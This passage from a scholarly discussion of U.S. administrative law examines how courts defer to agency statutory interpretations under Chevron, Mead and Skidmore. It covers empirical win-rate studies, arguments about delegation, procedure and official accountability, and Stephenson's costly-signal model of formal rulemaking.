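The Federal Communications Commission's ruling on wireless towers was hard to classify for a different reason. The court of appeals regarded it as an informal adjudication, yet the Commission had invited public comment before issuing it. The main question before the Supreme Court in *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013) was whether an agency could receive Chevron deference on the limits of its own power, and the majority said it could. Barnett and Walker point out that the majority never asked whether this ruling had the force of law, which *Mead* seemed to require. The majority noted that the Commission had general power to make rules and decide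 cases, and assumed that the Commission had used that power.

The majority in *City of Arlington* wanted a simple rule because it worried that if thirteen courts of appeals each weighed all the circumstances, no one could predict which agency rules were binding. Three dissenters would have examined whether Congress had delegated power over the specific provision, and Justice Breyer wrote separately to keep his list of factors from *Barnhart*. The Federal Communications Commission won, but other agencies using informal adjudication could not tell from the opinion whether the Commission's invitation to comment had mattered.

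Courts also disagreed about readings that an agency first put forward in litigation. Some gave them no weight, relying on the 1988 decision that Souter had cited in *Mead*, while five circuits gave them *Skidmore* weight. Those five seem to have the better argument, because the 1988 decision concerned the stronger kind of deference and left open whether a brief could earn respect by being persuasive. The circuits that expressly addressed agencies' amicus briefs in other parties' lawsuits, however, agreed on *Skidmore* weight.

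A court could avoid all these problems by holding that the result would be the same under any standard. Brookins, in *Confusion in the Circuit Courts*, later reviewed how the circuits handled informal interpretations and concluded that they were avoiding the puzzle. In the decisions Barnett and Walker collected, courts openly declined to choose a standard for 107 of 1,558 agency readings. That figure understates the practice, because a court could also accept a reading under *Skidmore*, or on its own view of the statute, without deciding whether *Chevron* applied.

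The circuits that chose a standard varied widely in how often they applied *Chevron* to informal interpretations. The D.C. Circuit, which hears a large share of agency cases, applied it to 71 of 88 (80.7 percent), while the Second Circuit, in New York, applied it to 6 of 37 (16.2 percent). The median circuit's rate was 36.8 percent. The two courts see different agencies and different documents, which may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The same letter probably had a much better chance of *Chevron* deference in Washington than in New York.

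There was more agreement about which considerations mattered. *Two Faces of Chevron* found that the courts of appeals gave agency expertise a larger role than the Supreme Court did, for example in judging whether a reading was reasonable. Barnett and Walker found that judges seldom relied on considerations such as political accountability or public reliance, but they likewise treat expertise, along with the stability of a reading, as an exception. They concluded that the circuits mostly preferred *Mead*'s more rule-like approach to Breyer's open-ended one. But *Mead*'s approach gave no clear answer for documents that fell between a full rule and an ordinary letter.

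### Agency win rates by form

William Eskridge and Lauren Baer published the most comprehensive count for the Supreme Court in 2008. According to Barnett and Walker, it covered the Court's decisions on agency readings of statutes from *Chevron* in 1984 to mid-2006. Eskridge and Baer coded 1,014 of these decisions for 156 variables, including the form of the agency's action and whether the agency's reading prevailed. Agencies won 68.3 percent of the time. The Court applied *Chevron* in only 8.3 percent of the decisions, about a quarter of those where it seemed applicable.

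Barnett and Walker searched for published court of appeals decisions from 2003 to 2013 that cited *Chevron*. Research assistants coded the decisions, and then Barnett or Walker checked each one. An opinion can address several agency readings, so they counted each reading separately and found 1,558 in 1,327 opinions. They counted a win for the agency if the court accepted its reading, whatever happened to the rest of the case. Overall, agencies won on 71.4 percent of the readings.

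The table sets the two counts side by side. Its last three columns concern the courts of appeals only.

| Form of the reading | Agency won, Supreme Court, 1984–2006 | Agency won, courts of appeals, 2003–2013 | Court applied *Chevron* | Agency won when *Chevron* applied | Agency won when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice-and-comment rule | 72.5% | 72.8% | 91.9% | 74.4% | 54.3% |
| Formal adjudication | 65.4% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 81.7% | 51.9% |
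| Informal interpretation | 68.1% | 65.0% | 44.8% | 78.6% | 54.0% |

The categories for the Supreme Court and the courts of appeals do not match perfectly. The Supreme Court's figure for rules includes executive orders. The courts of appeals' figure for formal adjudications includes immigration cases, which do not follow the APA's formal hearing provisions but which courts have treated as formal enough for *Chevron*. Including them lowers the agencies' win rate for formal adjudications, since agencies won 70.2 percent of the 386 readings in immigration cases and 84.7 percent of those in other formal adjudications.

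In the Supreme Court, informal interpretations did slightly better than formal adjudications, contrary to *Mead*'s ranking. Most of the period came before *Mead*, when the Court was not yet applying the test. Subject matter may also have played a part, since almost half of the formal adjudications that reached the Court were labor cases.

Results in the courts of appeals are closer to what *Mead* would predict. Agencies won more often with either formal procedure than with informal interpretation, although the advantage for rules was less than eight percentage points. Agencies that relied on a letter or manual still won nearly two-thirds of the time.

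This advantage disappears once the readings are separated by whether the court applied *Chevron*. When courts applied it, agencies won slightly more often with informal interpretations than with rules. When they did not, the win rates for the three forms were within three percentage points of one another. Rules did better overall mainly because courts applied *Chevron* to them about twice as often. If courts had applied it to informal interpretations as often as to rules, and the win rates in the last two columns had stayed the same, agencies would have won with informal interpretations about 77 percent of the time. But those rates might well have fallen, because the informal interpretations to which courts applied *Chevron* were probably the stronger ones.

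The last column is the most useful for judging whether formal procedure makes a reading more likely to be correct. A win under *Chevron* showed only that the agency's reading was permissible. When *Chevron* did not apply, an agency usually won only if it persuaded the court or the court reached the same reading on its own. Rules did no better than letters in those cases.

That comparison is weak evidence, though. The percentages imply that about 46 rules fell outside *Chevron*, so one decision changes their win rate by about two points. Those rules were also unusual, because a rule that had gone through notice and comment ordinarily qualified for *Chevron* deference. A court that withheld deference may have seen a defect in the rule or thought the question too important for the agency to decide. Typical rules might have won more often than these if judges had reviewed them without deference,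 but we can't tell from the count.

### Cases decided under Skidmore

*In Search of the Modern Skidmore Standard* (Hickman and Krueger 2007) examined five years of *Skidmore* cases in the courts of appeals after *Mead*. Agencies won just over 60 percent of them. Two earlier and much smaller studies had suggested that the standard helped agencies less.

Hickman and Krueger also examined how judges applied *Skidmore*. On one view, a judge interprets the statute independently and treats the agency's reading as one more argument. On the other, the judge uses a sliding scale of deference based on factors such as consistency and thoroughness, and may defer a good deal when those factors strongly favor the agency. They found that the courts overwhelmingly used the sliding scale. If so, agencies' success under *Skidmore* came partly from deference and not only from judges agreeing with their readings.

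Barnett and Walker found a somewhat lower win rate, 56.0 percent, but they counted only *Skidmore* cases that also cited *Chevron*. To check what this left out, they searched separately for decisions that cited *Skidmore* alone and found 55 relevant readings. Fifty of these were informal interpretations, and agencies won 31 of them. Adding those fifty to the main sample lowers the win rate for informal interpretations only from 65.0 to 64.7 percent, so the omission explains little of why informal interpretations did worse than rules.

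### Whether deference changed results

Barnett and Walker found a much larger difference between standards of review than between forms. Agencies won 77.4 percent of the time under *Chevron*, 56.0 percent under *Skidmore* and 38.5 percent when the court gave no deference. The administrative law scholar Richard Pierce had concluded from earlier studies that the choice of standard did not influence results much, because the ranges of agency win rates overlapped. Those ranges were 64 to 81.3 percent under *Chevron* and 55.1 to 70.9 percent under *Skidmore*. The only available figure for review without deference, from the Supreme Court, was 66 percent.

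Barnett and Walker thought their data refuted this for the courts of appeals. Their sample covered every circuit and agency over eleven years, whereas the lowest earlier figure for *Chevron* came from a study of only two politically contentious agencies. But their sample left out decisions that did not mention *Chevron*, and a court that found a statute clear and agreed with the agency had little reason to mention it. Including such decisions might considerably raise the 38.5 percent win rate without deference. Barnett and Walker acknowledged this, and they did not claim to have shown that the standard caused the result.

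Thomas Merrill made an early comparison of how often agencies won in the Supreme Court before and after *Chevron*, a method that does not rely on the standard a court says it is applying. Agencies won 75 percent of the relevant cases in the three years before the decision and 70 percent from 1984 to 1990, when the law was supposedly more favorable to them.

A much larger comparison covers roughly 500,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and the courts of appeals through 2020. It starts in 1875, when federal courts gained general power to hear cases under federal law. A language model picked out about 28,000 decisions that reviewed an agency's reading of a statute. Four law students then read hundreds of decisions and recorded whether the court had accepted the agency's reading, and a second model learned from these examples to do the same. On a common measure where missed cases and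 false alarms both lower the score and 1 is perfect, the first model scored 0.92 and the second 0.84.

The study compared agencies' win rates in three periods. Courts gave agencies relatively little deference on questions of law until 1937, when the Supreme Court became much friendlier to the New Deal. Deference then grew unevenly until 1984, when *Chevron* began the third period. In the courts of appeals, agencies won about 60 percent of the time in all three periods. In the Supreme Court, their win rate fell from about 60 to about 50 percent as deference supposedly increased. These averages are lower than Barnett and Walker's partly because the sample was not limited to cases that cite *Chevron*.

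Averages over such long periods can also reflect changes in the judges, the agencies and the statutes. The study therefore also compared decisions within five to forty years of each change, and some versions compared only decisions by the same judge or involving the same agency. Around 1984, almost none of the estimated changes were statistically distinguishable from zero. For the courts of appeals, all but one of the estimates were precise enough to rule out a change of five percentage points, which is about the difference an agency could expect if its case were moved to another circuit at random. The Supreme Court's results are less reliable because the justices choose most of their cases.

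This casts doubt on the idea that Chevron deference caused the whole twenty-four-point gap between agency win rates with and without it in Barnett and Walker's sample. It is weaker evidence about formality, because the study tested for changes around 1937 and 1984 but not around *Mead* in 2001, and its results do not distinguish rules from letters. Formal procedure could have helped some readings without changing the average for all of them.

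### Who chooses the standard, the case and the form

The two findings, a large gap between standards and almost no change over time, can both be correct if judges partly choose the standard to suit the result. The Sixth Circuit applied *Chevron* to 60.7 percent of agency readings, the lowest share of any circuit, and agencies won 88.2 percent of those. The D.C. Circuit applied it to 88.6 percent, the highest share, and agencies won 75.4 percent. Yet agencies' overall win rates were fairly close, at 69.0 percent in the Sixth Circuit and 72.6 percent in the D.C. Circuit. The Sixth Circuit may have reserved *Chevron* for readings it already found convincing, which would make the standard look more powerful there than it was.

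Judges could also choose whether to resolve a case at the first or second step of *Chevron*. Barnett and Walker found that agencies won 39.0 percent of the readings that courts resolved at the first step, where they found the statute clear, but 93.8 percent of those that reached the second. A judge who disliked the agency's reading could reject it by calling the statute clear, and the decision would still count as an application of *Chevron*. A judge who privately thought the agency's reading was the best one could uphold it as reasonable, and deference would then have no effect on the result.

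Barnett, Boyd and Walker report in *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics* that earlier researchers had found that politics influenced how courts of appeals reviewed agencies' readings of the law. Barnett and Walker observe that courts applied *Chevron* to conservative and liberal readings at nearly the same rate, 73.8 and 75.4 percent, which offers some reassurance that judges did not manipulate the standard. But those averages would look the same if conservative judges favored conservative readings and liberal judges favored liberal ones to a similar extent.

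Litigants influence the figures by choosing which disputes reach a court. Suing over a rule is expensive, so a company that expects the judge to defer may comply instead. If the readings that nobody challenges are mostly the agency's strongest, the remaining cases will make formal readings look weaker than they are. Government lawyers may also decline to ask for Chevron deference, or to appeal a trial court loss, when the case could produce a bad precedent.

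The study of 500,000 decisions tried to measure how much missing cases could matter by assuming first that agencies would have lost them all, then that they would have won them all. If a quarter of disputes stayed out of court before 1937 and 40 percent did afterwards, the true change in the win rate could be anywhere from a 14-point fall to an 11-point rise. The range is much narrower if the share of missing cases stayed the same. The narrower range is more plausible for 1984, because challengers sue over many important rules and the number of relevant appeals did not drop after *Chevron*. But this is a guess, especially for letters and manuals, which are harder to count.

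Agencies also choose the form of a reading, and this can make formal procedure look effective when it is not. The relevant quality of a reading here is its textual plausibility, meaning how close it is to the one a court would reach unaided. Suppose that judges ignore procedure entirely. They accept 90 percent of readings with high textual plausibility and 40 percent of readings with low plausibility, whatever the form. Suppose also that agencies are reluctant to spend years on a rule that may not survive, so they mostly use notice and comment for their more plausible readings. Courts then decide 100 cases of each kind:

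| Form | High plausibility | Low plausibility | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 80 readings, 72 wins | 20 readings, 8 wins | 80 of 100 |
| Informal | 40 readings, 36 wins | 60 readings, 24 wins | 60 of 100 |

Formal readings win twenty percentage points more often even though no judge considered form. Issuing one of the informal readings as a formal rule would not improve its chances. But form indicates which readings the agency was confident in, so it is useful evidence for someone who knows nothing else about a reading. In this example, a formal reading has an 80 percent chance of being highly plausible, compared with 40 percent for an informal one.

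The bias can also hide a real benefit of formal procedure. Suppose formal procedure raises weak readings' chance of winning in court from 40 to 50 percent, and agencies respond by using it mostly for those readings. If only a quarter of formal readings are highly plausible, formal readings overall win 60 percent of the time, the same as the informal readings in the table. A count of decisions would then show no advantage from the procedure.

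Some evidence suggests that agencies think this way. Walker surveyed 128 officials who draft rules, and two in five agreed or strongly agreed that an agency interprets more aggressively when it is confident of Chevron deference. Another two in five somewhat agreed. Their answers concern the standard of review rather than the choice between a rule and a letter, and some officials played down the influence of judicial review in their comments. But bolder readings would help explain why agencies' win rates hardly changed after 1984. They probably would not hide the whole effect of greater deference, because an agency gains nothing from a reading that a court strikes down, so it has reason to hold back enough to improve its chance of winning.

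To separate these explanations, coders would have to judge how plausible each reading was without knowing the court's decision. None of Barnett and Walker's thirty-seven variables records such a judgment, and they doubted that a perfect test was possible, because a researcher would first have to know the correct answer in every case.

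## What procedure was supposed to show

Counts of wins and losses in court could not establish whether formal procedure improves an agency's reading of the law, so the judges and scholars who wanted procedure to matter relied on other arguments. Many treated formal procedure as a sign that the agency was using lawmaking power Congress had given it. Some also thought that agencies make fairer and better-considered decisions when they take public comment and give reasons. A rival view was that courts should pay more attention to which official took responsibility for the decision than to the procedure used.

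These arguments usually lead to the same result, because a typical rule comes from the head of an agency, after public comment, under a power granted by Congress. They lead to different results for two less typical documents. Suppose a statute lets a Secretary make rules about wages. Her staff spend a year studying how courts and investigators have treated employees who sleep at work. She then reviews and signs a long letter to one employer that explains the department's reading and answers the obvious objections, but nobody outside the department has had a chance to comment. On another question under the same statute, she completes notice and comment and issues a final rule, but explains in only two sentences why she rejected hundreds of objections.

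### Delegated power

In *Chevron's Domain*, Merrill and Hickman (2001) worked out the delegation argument in detail. They explain that before 1984, courts had a duty to accept an agency's reading only where Congress had expressly told the agency to define a term or to prescribe how to carry out a provision. In other cases, judges could choose whether to defer. *Chevron* extended the duty by treating gaps and ambiguities in a statute as implied delegations.

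Merrill and Hickman considered three possible foundations for this wider duty: the constitutional separation of powers, a norm that judges had developed, and the presumed intent of Congress. They chose the third. The APA requires a reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law", and a duty to defer is easier to reconcile with that requirement if Congress imposed both.

"Chevron's Domain" inferred that Congress wanted an agency to be the main interpreter of a statute when two conditions were met, much the same ones that *Mead* soon adopted. The agency must have power to act with the force of law, and it must have used that power in a binding rule or decision. An agency that only distributes money, investigates or prosecutes would fail the first condition. Even when an agency met both, a challenger could show from the statute as a whole that Congress clearly did not want it to be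 the main interpreter.

Under this test, the Secretary's letter gets only Skidmore weight, because she could have made a binding rule and did not. The thinly reasoned rule qualifies for Chevron deference, because the test does not depend on the quality of her reasons. A court might still refuse to defer because she explained the rule so badly, as the Supreme Court did in *Encino*, but it would need a separate principle.

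Barron and Kagan (2001), in *Chevron's Nondelegation Doctrine*, argue that an agency's power to bind people does not imply a power to settle what the statute means. Congress could let an agency issue binding rules and still expect courts to review the agency's legal interpretations independently. Courts often did so before *Chevron*, when Congress enacted the most important regulatory statutes. Congress could also withhold the power to bind and still expect courts to defer. An order of the National Labor Relations Board binds nobody until a court enforces it, yet courts have long deferred to the Board's interpretations of labor law.

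Congress rarely says which arrangement it wants. Barron and Kagan found a few exceptions, such as a 1999 statute that directs courts to settle certain disputes between federal and state insurance regulators "without unequal deference". The customs statute in *Mead* also contained a clue in the agency's favor, a provision that a tariff classification "is presumed to be correct" in court. The Supreme Court could have answered that these words only put the burden of proof on the importer, but it discussed them only in a footnote. Barron and Kagan concluded that judges who claimed to find Congress's intent were usually making their own policy judgment about who should decide.

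Bressman, in *Reclaiming the Legal Fiction of Congressional Delegation* (2011), agrees that the intent is a fiction but thinks it an ordinary one, since judges often ask what a reasonable legislature would have intended on a point that legislators may never have considered. She also argues that this fiction is realistic. Legislative staff had confirmed in interviews that legislators use deliberate ambiguity to reach agreement, and political scientists had argued that Congress designs agency procedures partly to monitor how agencies use broad powers. If so, Congress may well be more willing to delegate a question when it knows the agency will have to work in public.

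Bressman's later work with Abbe Gluck, *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), tested these assumptions more directly by surveying 137 congressional staff members from both parties, both chambers and several committees about how they draft statutes. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, reports that 82 percent of the staff knew *Chevron* by name but only 28 percent knew *Mead*. Yet 88 percent said that authority to use notice and comment, the sign of delegation that *Mead* emphasized, was always or often relevant. Since most of them did not recognize *Mead*, they were probably not just repeating what the Court had said.

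The staff also gave reasons why statutes contain ambiguities. Delegating decisions to agencies was a reason for 91 percent of the staff, but 92 percent named lack of time, 93 percent the complexity of the issue and 99 percent the need for consensus. These reasons can overlap, but a phrase that is unclear because the drafters ran out of time does not obviously grant power to anyone.

The 88 percent figure supports only half of the delegation argument. It concerns whether Congress authorized notice and comment. In the example, Congress authorized it for the whole statute, which covers both the letter and the rule, so the figure does not show that drafters wanted courts to treat the two documents differently. The staff were also describing their own practice, decades after Congress had passed many of the statutes that agencies administer.

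Manning (2015) found the survey illuminating but raised a more basic objection, that it did not answer the old reasons for doubting that a legislature has an intent for judges to discover. The staff surveyed also gave some reason not to read much into small differences between statutes. In the second part of the study, Bressman and Gluck report that respondents repeatedly mentioned how much personnel and Congress's structure and procedures determine the details of drafting.

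### Comment, reasons and fairness

When Souter wrote in *Mead* that formal procedure promotes "fairness and deliberation", he combined two benefits, and a procedure can provide one without the other. Notice and comment is fair because people can object to a reading before it binds them. Merrill and Hickman also relied on fairness, fearing that an agency could avoid hearing from the public if courts gave its letters *Chevron* deference. Deliberation concerns the quality of the decision. Home-care workers can tell the department how often clients wake them at night, which it may not know. A department that has to publish its reasons may also notice that some are weak.

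The Secretary's letter was carefully reasoned, though she issued it without giving people a fair chance to object. Her rule gave everyone that chance, but her two-sentence reply to the objections suggests that she hardly considered them. If a court values procedure only as a sign of careful thought, it should prefer the letter, because it can read both documents and see which is better reasoned. It would have reason to prefer the rule only if it valued the opportunity to be heard for its own sake.

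Barron and Kagan doubted that notice and comment did much for deliberation either. Courts had required agencies to publish their supporting data and respond to objections in detail, so agencies did most of their work before they announced a proposal and were then reluctant to change it. E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency, compared the process to Japanese Kabuki theater, a stylized performance of something that really happens elsewhere. A large file of comments therefore doesn't prove that anyone listened. But an agency that expects hostile comments may write a better proposal to begin with, even if the comments themselves change nothing.

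Procedure is also burdensome, and agencies often skip it for reasons unrelated to the merits of their reading of the law. Barron and Kagan cite a study of the 2,061 rules that agencies published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, in the first half of 1987. Agencies issued 900 of them without notice and comment, and in 711 of those cases they relied, explicitly or implicitly, on the APA's exception for "good cause". Agencies also issue far more informal documents than rules. The Internal Revenue Service's tax regulations filled about a foot of library shelf, while its rulings and similar publications filled nearly twenty feet.

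An agency that had to use notice and comment for all of this material might say less. Judge Richard Posner wrote in a 1996 case that an agency does the people it regulates "a favor" when it announces its reading before enforcing it. An importer who wants to know the duty on a shipment of day planners would gain little from a process that took years. The lack of public comment on a customs letter is therefore better evidence of how many questions Customs has to answer than of how good its answer is.

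*The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley 2019) extends these doubts to all of administrative law. Lawyers commonly defend strict procedures by saying they make powerful agencies legitimate and stop private interests from capturing them. Bagley calls this largely a myth. He accepts that procedures can help, but thinks they help less directly than lawyers assume and may worsen the problems they are supposed to solve.

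Procedures also favor whoever benefits when an agency does nothing. Bagley's example is the Regulatory Accountability Act, a 2017 bill that would have required oral hearings with cross-examination for the most important rules. In his account, its Republican supporters wanted to make regulation harder, and its opponents knew this. He adds that an agency without legally required procedures is not necessarily careless or unsupervised. Congress and the President can still restrain it, and agencies adopt their own internal procedures, much as the Secretary's staff did before she signed the letter.

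Bagley mainly argues against the belief that the law should demand more procedure. His argument does not show that completed procedures are worthless as evidence, because an agency might spend too much on public comment and still reach a somewhat better reading of the law. The argument does more to weaken the assumption that a reading is less legitimate because an agency adopted it with fewer formal steps.

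Deference may also have worked against deliberation. *Inside Agency Statutory Interpretation* reports Walker's survey of rule drafters, mentioned earlier, at agencies that included seven executive departments. Most respondents agreed at least somewhat that an agency interprets more aggressively when it is confident of Chevron deference. Notice and comment was the most dependable way to obtain that deference, so the procedure that exposed an agency's reading to criticism may also have encouraged the agency to start with a less plausible reading.

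### Whether hearings belong beside rules

*Mead* put notice and comment and formal adjudication together at the top of the ranking, although they encourage different kinds of interpretation. *Agency Statutory Interpretation and Policymaking Form* (Stack 2009) tentatively argues that an agency's approach to a statute depends partly on the form in which it acts. The APA's ban on private contacts with the decision-makers in a formal adjudication applies to politicians as well as the parties. In a 1993 case, the court of appeals held that the ban covered even the President, after environmental groups alleged that the White House had pressed three members of a seven-member committee to grant an exemption from the Endangered Species Act.

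The APA has no such prohibition for notice-and-comment rulemaking. The White House reviews agencies' rules through its budget office, and courts accept that the President needs to keep those rules consistent with administration policy. Stack concludes that an agency conducting a formal hearing should interpret a statute much as a court would, whereas an agency making a rule may properly give more weight to political direction and to its own budget. He recognizes that politics still influences adjudication indirectly, by affecting which cases an agency brings.

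If Stack is right, someone trying to predict a court's reading might learn more from a formal adjudication than from a rule. That advantage would come from the adjudicator's independence. As Scalia pointed out, a hearing held mainly to establish facts does not by itself make anyone better at interpreting statutes.

The same independence makes Chevron deference harder to justify for adjudications, because the Court had defended that deference partly on the ground that agencies answer to an elected President. In *Narrowing Chevron's Domain*, Hickman and Nielson (2021) proposed reserving Chevron deference for rulemaking and withdrawing it from most if not all adjudications. This was a change of position for Hickman, who had supported deference for binding adjudications when she wrote with Merrill in 2001. Hickman and Nielson argued that delegation, expertise and accountability all fit rulemaking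 better, and they raised concerns about due process and about how courts could administer the doctrine. They also compiled the relevant Supreme Court cases and found that the Court had seldom applied *Chevron* to adjudications, which made the precedent for doing so fairly weak.

Barnett and Walker's count shows that the practice was much better established in the courts of appeals. Barron and Kagan had also defended agencies that make policy case by case. An agency may not know enough about a new problem to write a sensible general rule, and the Supreme Court accepted in 1947 that an agency could choose adjudication for that reason. This is a good argument for letting agencies decide cases, but it does not explain why a court should have to accept the legal reading in the decision. Hickman and Nielson therefore seem to have the stronger argument where deference depends on political accountability.

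### The official who takes responsibility

Barron and Kagan wanted courts to ask who had made a decision instead of how. Most statutes that delegate power name a particular official, often a cabinet secretary or the head of a bureau, though they usually let that official pass the work to subordinates. Under their proposal, a court would give Chevron deference only if the named official had adopted the reading as her own. Before the reading became final, she or her close advisers would have to give it a meaningful review, and she would then have to issue it and its reasoning under her name. If she left the decision to a subordinate, the reading would receive only Skidmore weight.

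They gave two main reasons. A secretary owes her position to the President and the Senate, testifies before Congress and attracts press attention, so she is politically accountable in a way that career staff and judges are not. Her involvement should also improve the agency's work, because staff will prepare more carefully if they expect her to question them, and she can see whether one office's reading conflicts with another's.

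The Secretary's letter would therefore earn Chevron deference, although it went to a single employer without public comment. Her thinly reasoned rule would probably earn it too, if she or her advisers had actually reviewed it. If she had delegated the rule to a subordinate who issued it in his own name, it would not earn deference, despite the notice and comment. Neither would the customs letter in *Mead*. The statute named only the Customs Service, so Barron and Kagan treated its Commissioner as the responsible official, and he had not issued the letter. Unlike Scalia, who looked for the agency's official position, they would not have let senior lawyers make up for this by defending the letter in a brief, because by then an agency has strong reasons to stand by what it has done, even if it would not make the same decision again.

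Barron and Kagan argued that political risk would stop secretaries from signing everything to win deference. Their example was a November 1999 letter in which an official at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, part of the Department of Labor, told a company that federal workplace safety standards applied to employees' home offices. After the letter appeared on the department's website, businesses, members of Congress and the White House protested. The Secretary of Labor said that her office had never received it for review, and the head of the safety agency blamed a failure of internal clearance, explanations that neither could have given if the Secretary had signed the letter.

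The episode supports Barron and Kagan's claim that senior officials are careful about what they sign, but it is weaker evidence that a signed reading is correct. The safety official may have interpreted the statute accurately, and people protested because many found the consequences of his answer absurd or intrusive. A secretary might refuse to sign such a letter to avoid an unpopular reading as easily as to avoid a mistaken one. Barron and Kagan acknowledge that senior review makes decisions more political, and welcome this as a counterweight to bureaucratic habit. They also accept that senior officials may be more willing than career staff to break with past practice.

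Another worry is that secretaries do not have time to review everything. Barron and Kagan answered that they would not have to. An agency could keep issuing letters through junior officials and accept closer judicial review, and they expected secretaries to step in mainly where deference mattered most. That answer is convincing, but under it many careful readings would never carry the Secretary's name, so an importer or employer could not infer from a junior official's signature that a letter was poorly considered.

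### Authority to decide and reasons to believe

Delegation is an argument for treating an agency's rule as binding. If Congress gave the Secretary a choice and she used that power lawfully, her rule binds employers, and under *Chevron* it bound courts as well. Her power is no reason to think she understood the statute better than anyone else, though where Congress left the answer to her, there may be no better answer than hers.

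A senior official's responsibility for a reading is also mostly a reason to give it binding force. An elected President's appointee has a better claim than a junior lawyer to make a policy choice for the public, even if she is no more accurate. The expectation of senior review may add some evidential weight if it makes staff more careful, but it also brings in political considerations that have little to do with the best reading of the text.

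Souter grouped fairness and deliberation together, but they support different kinds of authority. Fairness bears on whether a reading should bind, since a chance to be heard helps to justify imposing a rule on people who disagree with it. Deliberation bears on evidential weight, because a reading that has survived serious criticism is more likely to be right. That link depends on whether the criticism was serious and whether the agency considered it, and the form of the document doesn't establish either.

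An employer with both of the Secretary's documents should therefore comply with the rule, but have more confidence in the letter as a guide to how a court would probably read the law on its own. Public comment could still add something that a careful reader of the letter would miss, because the Secretary answered only the objections her staff thought of, and an employer or a union might have raised a better one.

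## Formal procedure as a costly signal

Public comment and published reasons always take an agency time and effort, whether or not they improve its reading of the law. A court can learn from that effort even if the procedure left the reading unchanged, because an agency that spends years on a rule presumably cares about the result. Stephenson's *The Strategic Substitution Effect* (2006) expresses this idea in a small mathematical model. Under the model's assumptions, a court does learn something useful from formal procedure, but formal readings are on average further from the court's own understanding of the text than informal ones.

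His running example is the Clean Water Act, which forbids dumping dredged or fill material into "navigable waters" without a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Suppose a court thinks this phrase most naturally covers rivers and lakes that boats can use. Including the wetlands beside them would stretch the text a little, and including isolated ponds would stretch it further. The Corps wants a broad definition so that it can protect the whole water system. The court respects the Corps's expertise and thinks Congress left the agency some discretion, so it will accept some stretching if the ponds really matter to the Corps's work. But the Corps knows much better than the court how much the ponds matter, and it has an incentive to call every issue vital.

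A costly signal is an action that takes too much effort to be worthwhile unless the claim behind it is true. The Corps would not spend years making a rule about ponds if it hardly cared about the issue, so a court can take the rule as evidence that the issue matters to the Corps. Stephenson suggests that Chief Justice Roberts may have reasoned this way in *Rapanos v. United States* (2006), where he criticized the Corps for abandoning a proposed rule on its jurisdiction while still reading that jurisdiction broadly. Stephenson admits that judges rarely give this reason for their interest in procedure.

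### The agency's choice and the court's

The model has one agency, one court and five quantities:

- θ (theta) is how much the issue matters to the agency, from 0 to 1. The agency knows it. The court knows only that every value is equally likely, so its best initial estimate is 0.5.
- s is how far the agency stretches the text. At 0, the agency's reading is the one the court would reach unaided, and textual plausibility falls as s rises.
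- k is the cost of formal procedure to the agency, including delay, staff time, money and perhaps unwelcome attention from Congress.
- δ (delta) is the weight the court gives to the agency's policy aims relative to its own view of the text.
- α (alpha) is the informality discount, the fraction by which the court reduces that weight when the agency has not used formal procedure. At 0 there is no reduction, and at 1 the court gives the agency's aims no weight unless it acted formally.

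The agency first learns θ, then chooses s and decides whether to use formal procedure. The court sees both choices and either upholds the agency's reading or substitutes its own. The agency gains θ × s if the court upholds its reading and nothing if the court rejects it. In either case, the agency loses k if it used formal procedure.

If the court upholds a formal reading, it gains δ × θ × s, because it values the agency's aims, and loses s², because it dislikes stretching the text and dislikes large stretches disproportionately. For an informal reading, (1 − α)δ replaces δ. If the court rejects the reading, it gets zero. The court cannot observe θ, so it estimates θ and upholds a formal reading as long as s is at most δ times that estimate. The agency can predict this limit and stretches the text exactly that far.

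Additional latitude is worth more to an agency when the issue is more important. If formal procedure is worth its cost at one level of importance, it is therefore worth it at every higher level. This gives a threshold, T, at and above which the agency acts formally. A court that sees formal procedure infers that θ lies between T and 1, and takes the midpoint, (1 + T)/2, as its estimate. If the agency acted informally, the estimate is T/2. The formal stretch s1 and the informal stretch s0 follow from these estimates:

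s1 = δ(1 + T)/2

s0 = (1 − α)δT/2

Subtracting the second from the first shows that formal procedure earns the agency an additional stretch of δ(1 + αT)/2. At the threshold, this additional stretch is worth exactly what the procedure costs, so T × δ(1 + αT)/2 = k. Rearranging gives:

T = 2k/[δ(1 + αT)]

The equation is an ordinary quadratic, although T appears on both sides unless α is 0. If its solution is 1 or more, no agency chooses formal procedure.

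Suppose δ = 1, α = 0 and k = 0.2. The threshold is then 0.4, so the agency uses formal procedure for the most important 60 percent of issues. The court estimates importance at 0.7 after a formal act and 0.2 after an informal one, and because δ is 1, these are also the stretches it allows. If the ponds have an importance of 0.9 to the Corps, the extra 0.5 of stretch is worth 0.45, which is more than k, so the Corps uses formal procedure. If their importance is only 0.1, the extra stretch is worth 0.05, which is less than k, so the Corps issues a memorandum with a more modest definition instead.

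### Why formal readings stretch further

In this example the formal reading is three and a half times as far from the court's own reading as the informal one, even though α is 0 and the judges place no value on procedure for its own sake. Stephenson calls this the strategic substitution effect. An agency can win a court's approval by moderating its reading or by going through formal procedure, so an agency that uses formal procedure has less need to moderate its reading.

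Formality therefore signals that an issue is important to the agency, not that the agency's reading is right. In this model, someone who knew only whether a reading was formal should expect a formal one to be a worse guide to what the court would decide on its own. The court knows this but upholds the formal reading because it cares about the agency's aims. The agency always judges correctly how far the court will let it go, so the court upholds every reading, formal or informal. Counting agencies' wins therefore could not show that formal readings are less plausible, even without the selection effects that distort real counts.

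In Stephenson's model, when formal procedure becomes more burdensome, the court gives agencies more room whether or not they use it. If k rises from 0.2 to 0.3 in the example, the formal stretch rises to 0.8 and the informal one to 0.3. An agency that still uses formal procedure must care a great deal about the issue, and one that doesn't may still care somewhat. Yet the average stretch stays at 0.5, because the agency now uses formal procedure for only 40 percent of issues. With an informality discount, the average falls. Critics who complain that courts have made rulemaking too burdensome therefore overlook a possible benefit, that agencies driven to informal documents may stay closer to the text.

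He offered two interpretations of *Mead*. It may have only described what courts already did, since they would allow formal readings more latitude even with no informality discount. Or it may have increased the discount, which would make both formal and informal readings more plausible. In the example, raising α from 0 to 0.5 reduces the formal stretch from 0.70 to 0.67 and the informal one from 0.20 to 0.09. But the threshold also falls, from 0.40 to 0.34. On issues between those values, the agency switches from an informal reading with a stretch of 0.20 to a formal one with a stretch of 0.67, so *Mead* would have made agencies less faithful to the text.

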